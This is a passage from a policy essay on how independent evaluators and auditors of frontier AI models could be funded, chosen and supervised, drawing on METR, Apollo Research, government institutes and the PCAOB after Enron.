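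Some critics suspect the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. An evaluator with that outlook might exaggerate a risk. If so, its warnings deserve less weight and its reassurances more, just as a company's admission of a problem is more credible than its praise of itself. METR has agreed several times that the risk from Anthropic's models was low or very low, and anyone who thinks METR is alarmist should find those judgments more convincing for that reason.

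Independence also can't make up for a lack of agreed methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and about independence. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in her own name, makes the argument at more length in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She wants the evidence itself to be public, so that standards don't grow out of private judgement. This would reduce how much people have to trust any one evaluator, but the November redactions show how much companies will resist it.

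### Comparing the possible checkers

The Center for Democracy and Technology lists several kinds of body that recent proposals would put in charge of the checking, and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The table compares five.

| Checker | Independence | Skill | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | Weak while the company chooses and pays | Varies; can recruit quickly | Whatever the contract allows | Can withhold its endorsement |
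| Non-profit evaluator | No fee, but needs donors and the company's goodwill | High, with few staff | Sometimes deep, but revocable | Can publish, subject to redaction |
| Government institute | No commercial stake, but political motives | High in some fields; may know state secrets | Voluntary in Britain; a legal right for the EU's AI Office | None in Britain; fines and recalls in the EU |
| Industry standards body | Weak if members fund and run it | Can borrow members' experts | A condition of membership | Whatever members agree to, unless a law adds more |
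| Auditors under a public board | Moderate; clients may still pay, but the board inspects the work | Depends on training enough auditors | Set by law | The board can punish auditors; a regulator must deal with the company |

Evaluators disagree about whether to charge for their work. METR refuses fees, but Apollo Research, which also tests models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in older industries. A field that relies on donations will probably stay small, and donors' opinions could also influence its work. Apollo manages the conflict of interest with an internal policy, whereas the Gujarat reform removed it by paying auditors from a central fund. A similar fund would satisfy both organisations' concerns, since evaluators would be paid properly, but not by the company whose models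 they test.

Government institutes have the clearest advantage over private bodies because they don't need the company's fees or future business. But a government may want its own companies to beat foreign rivals, or may be planning to buy the model for its armed forces. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That aim is legitimate for a trade ministry but could conflict with a safety tester's work. Officials who find that a model is very good at hacking might also prefer to keep the finding secret and use the model for hacking themselves. FAA managers had no shares in Boeing, but they still overruled their own experts at the company's request.

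It helps, however, that governments and companies have different motives. A ministry that wants to win a technology race will sometimes, but not always, share a company's wish to hide a failed biology test. Two institutes from different countries, or an institute and a non-profit, are less likely to share a reason to stay silent than two firms hired by the same company. Even these bodies aren't wholly separate, since METR takes some money from Britain's AISI and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

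Hassabis modelled his proposed industry body on the brokers' authority, which answers to a federal agency and has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its funding. An AI body with six members, each paying a sixth of the budget, would find it much harder to fail the chat company's model. It could write good common tests, but it shouldn't be the only judge of the results.

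American company accounting has the most developed system for supervising auditors. After the firm Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits, and can fine or ban them. The same law gave responsibility for hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers, restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. The board's inspections resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors, whereas Gujarat's were assigned at random and paid centrally.

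Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits, although the proposal would also subject those organisations to inspection. Revoking accreditation is a weaker threat when there are few auditors. Andersen's collapse left four firms auditing most large American companies, and a regulator is reluctant to close one of four. If only three teams can audit the chat model, a threat to ban one isn't very credible. The board would need milder penalties, such as publishing the faults it finds in each audit.

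### What could change now, and what needs a law

Companies and evaluators could adopt many of these reforms by contract within weeks. They could publish the terms of each engagement, including who may redact what, and disclose all financial ties, including the dollar value of free model use. Anthropic could drop its right to sign off on new evaluators' reports. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A one-year gap would be hard to manage in a field with so few experts, but evaluators could start with a narrower rule that nobody reviews a company they have just left or are negotiating to join.

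A contract can also discourage a company from dismissing its evaluator. The chat company could hire its evaluator for a fixed three years and agree that either side must publish its reasons if it ends the contract early.

Pooled funding needs no statute either. Several companies, with or without foundations, could set up a fund whose trustees choose the evaluator for each model and pay a second team to recheck part of the work. The fund could be ready for the audits promised under the White House accord, but the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December and will probably choose their own the first time. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would also let the second team check whether the first had been lenient.

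The company most likely to deceive is the least likely to join a voluntary fund. Only a law can make every developer pay, stop a company from refusing the auditor it is given, and guarantee access that the company can't withdraw after a bad report. A law is also the only way to penalise a company for obstructing an audit or protect an auditor from being sued for an honest finding. The EU is closest, since its AI Office can already appoint independent experts of its own choosing to examine a model. Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028, so its legislature has a little over a year to decide whether companies should pick their own auditors.
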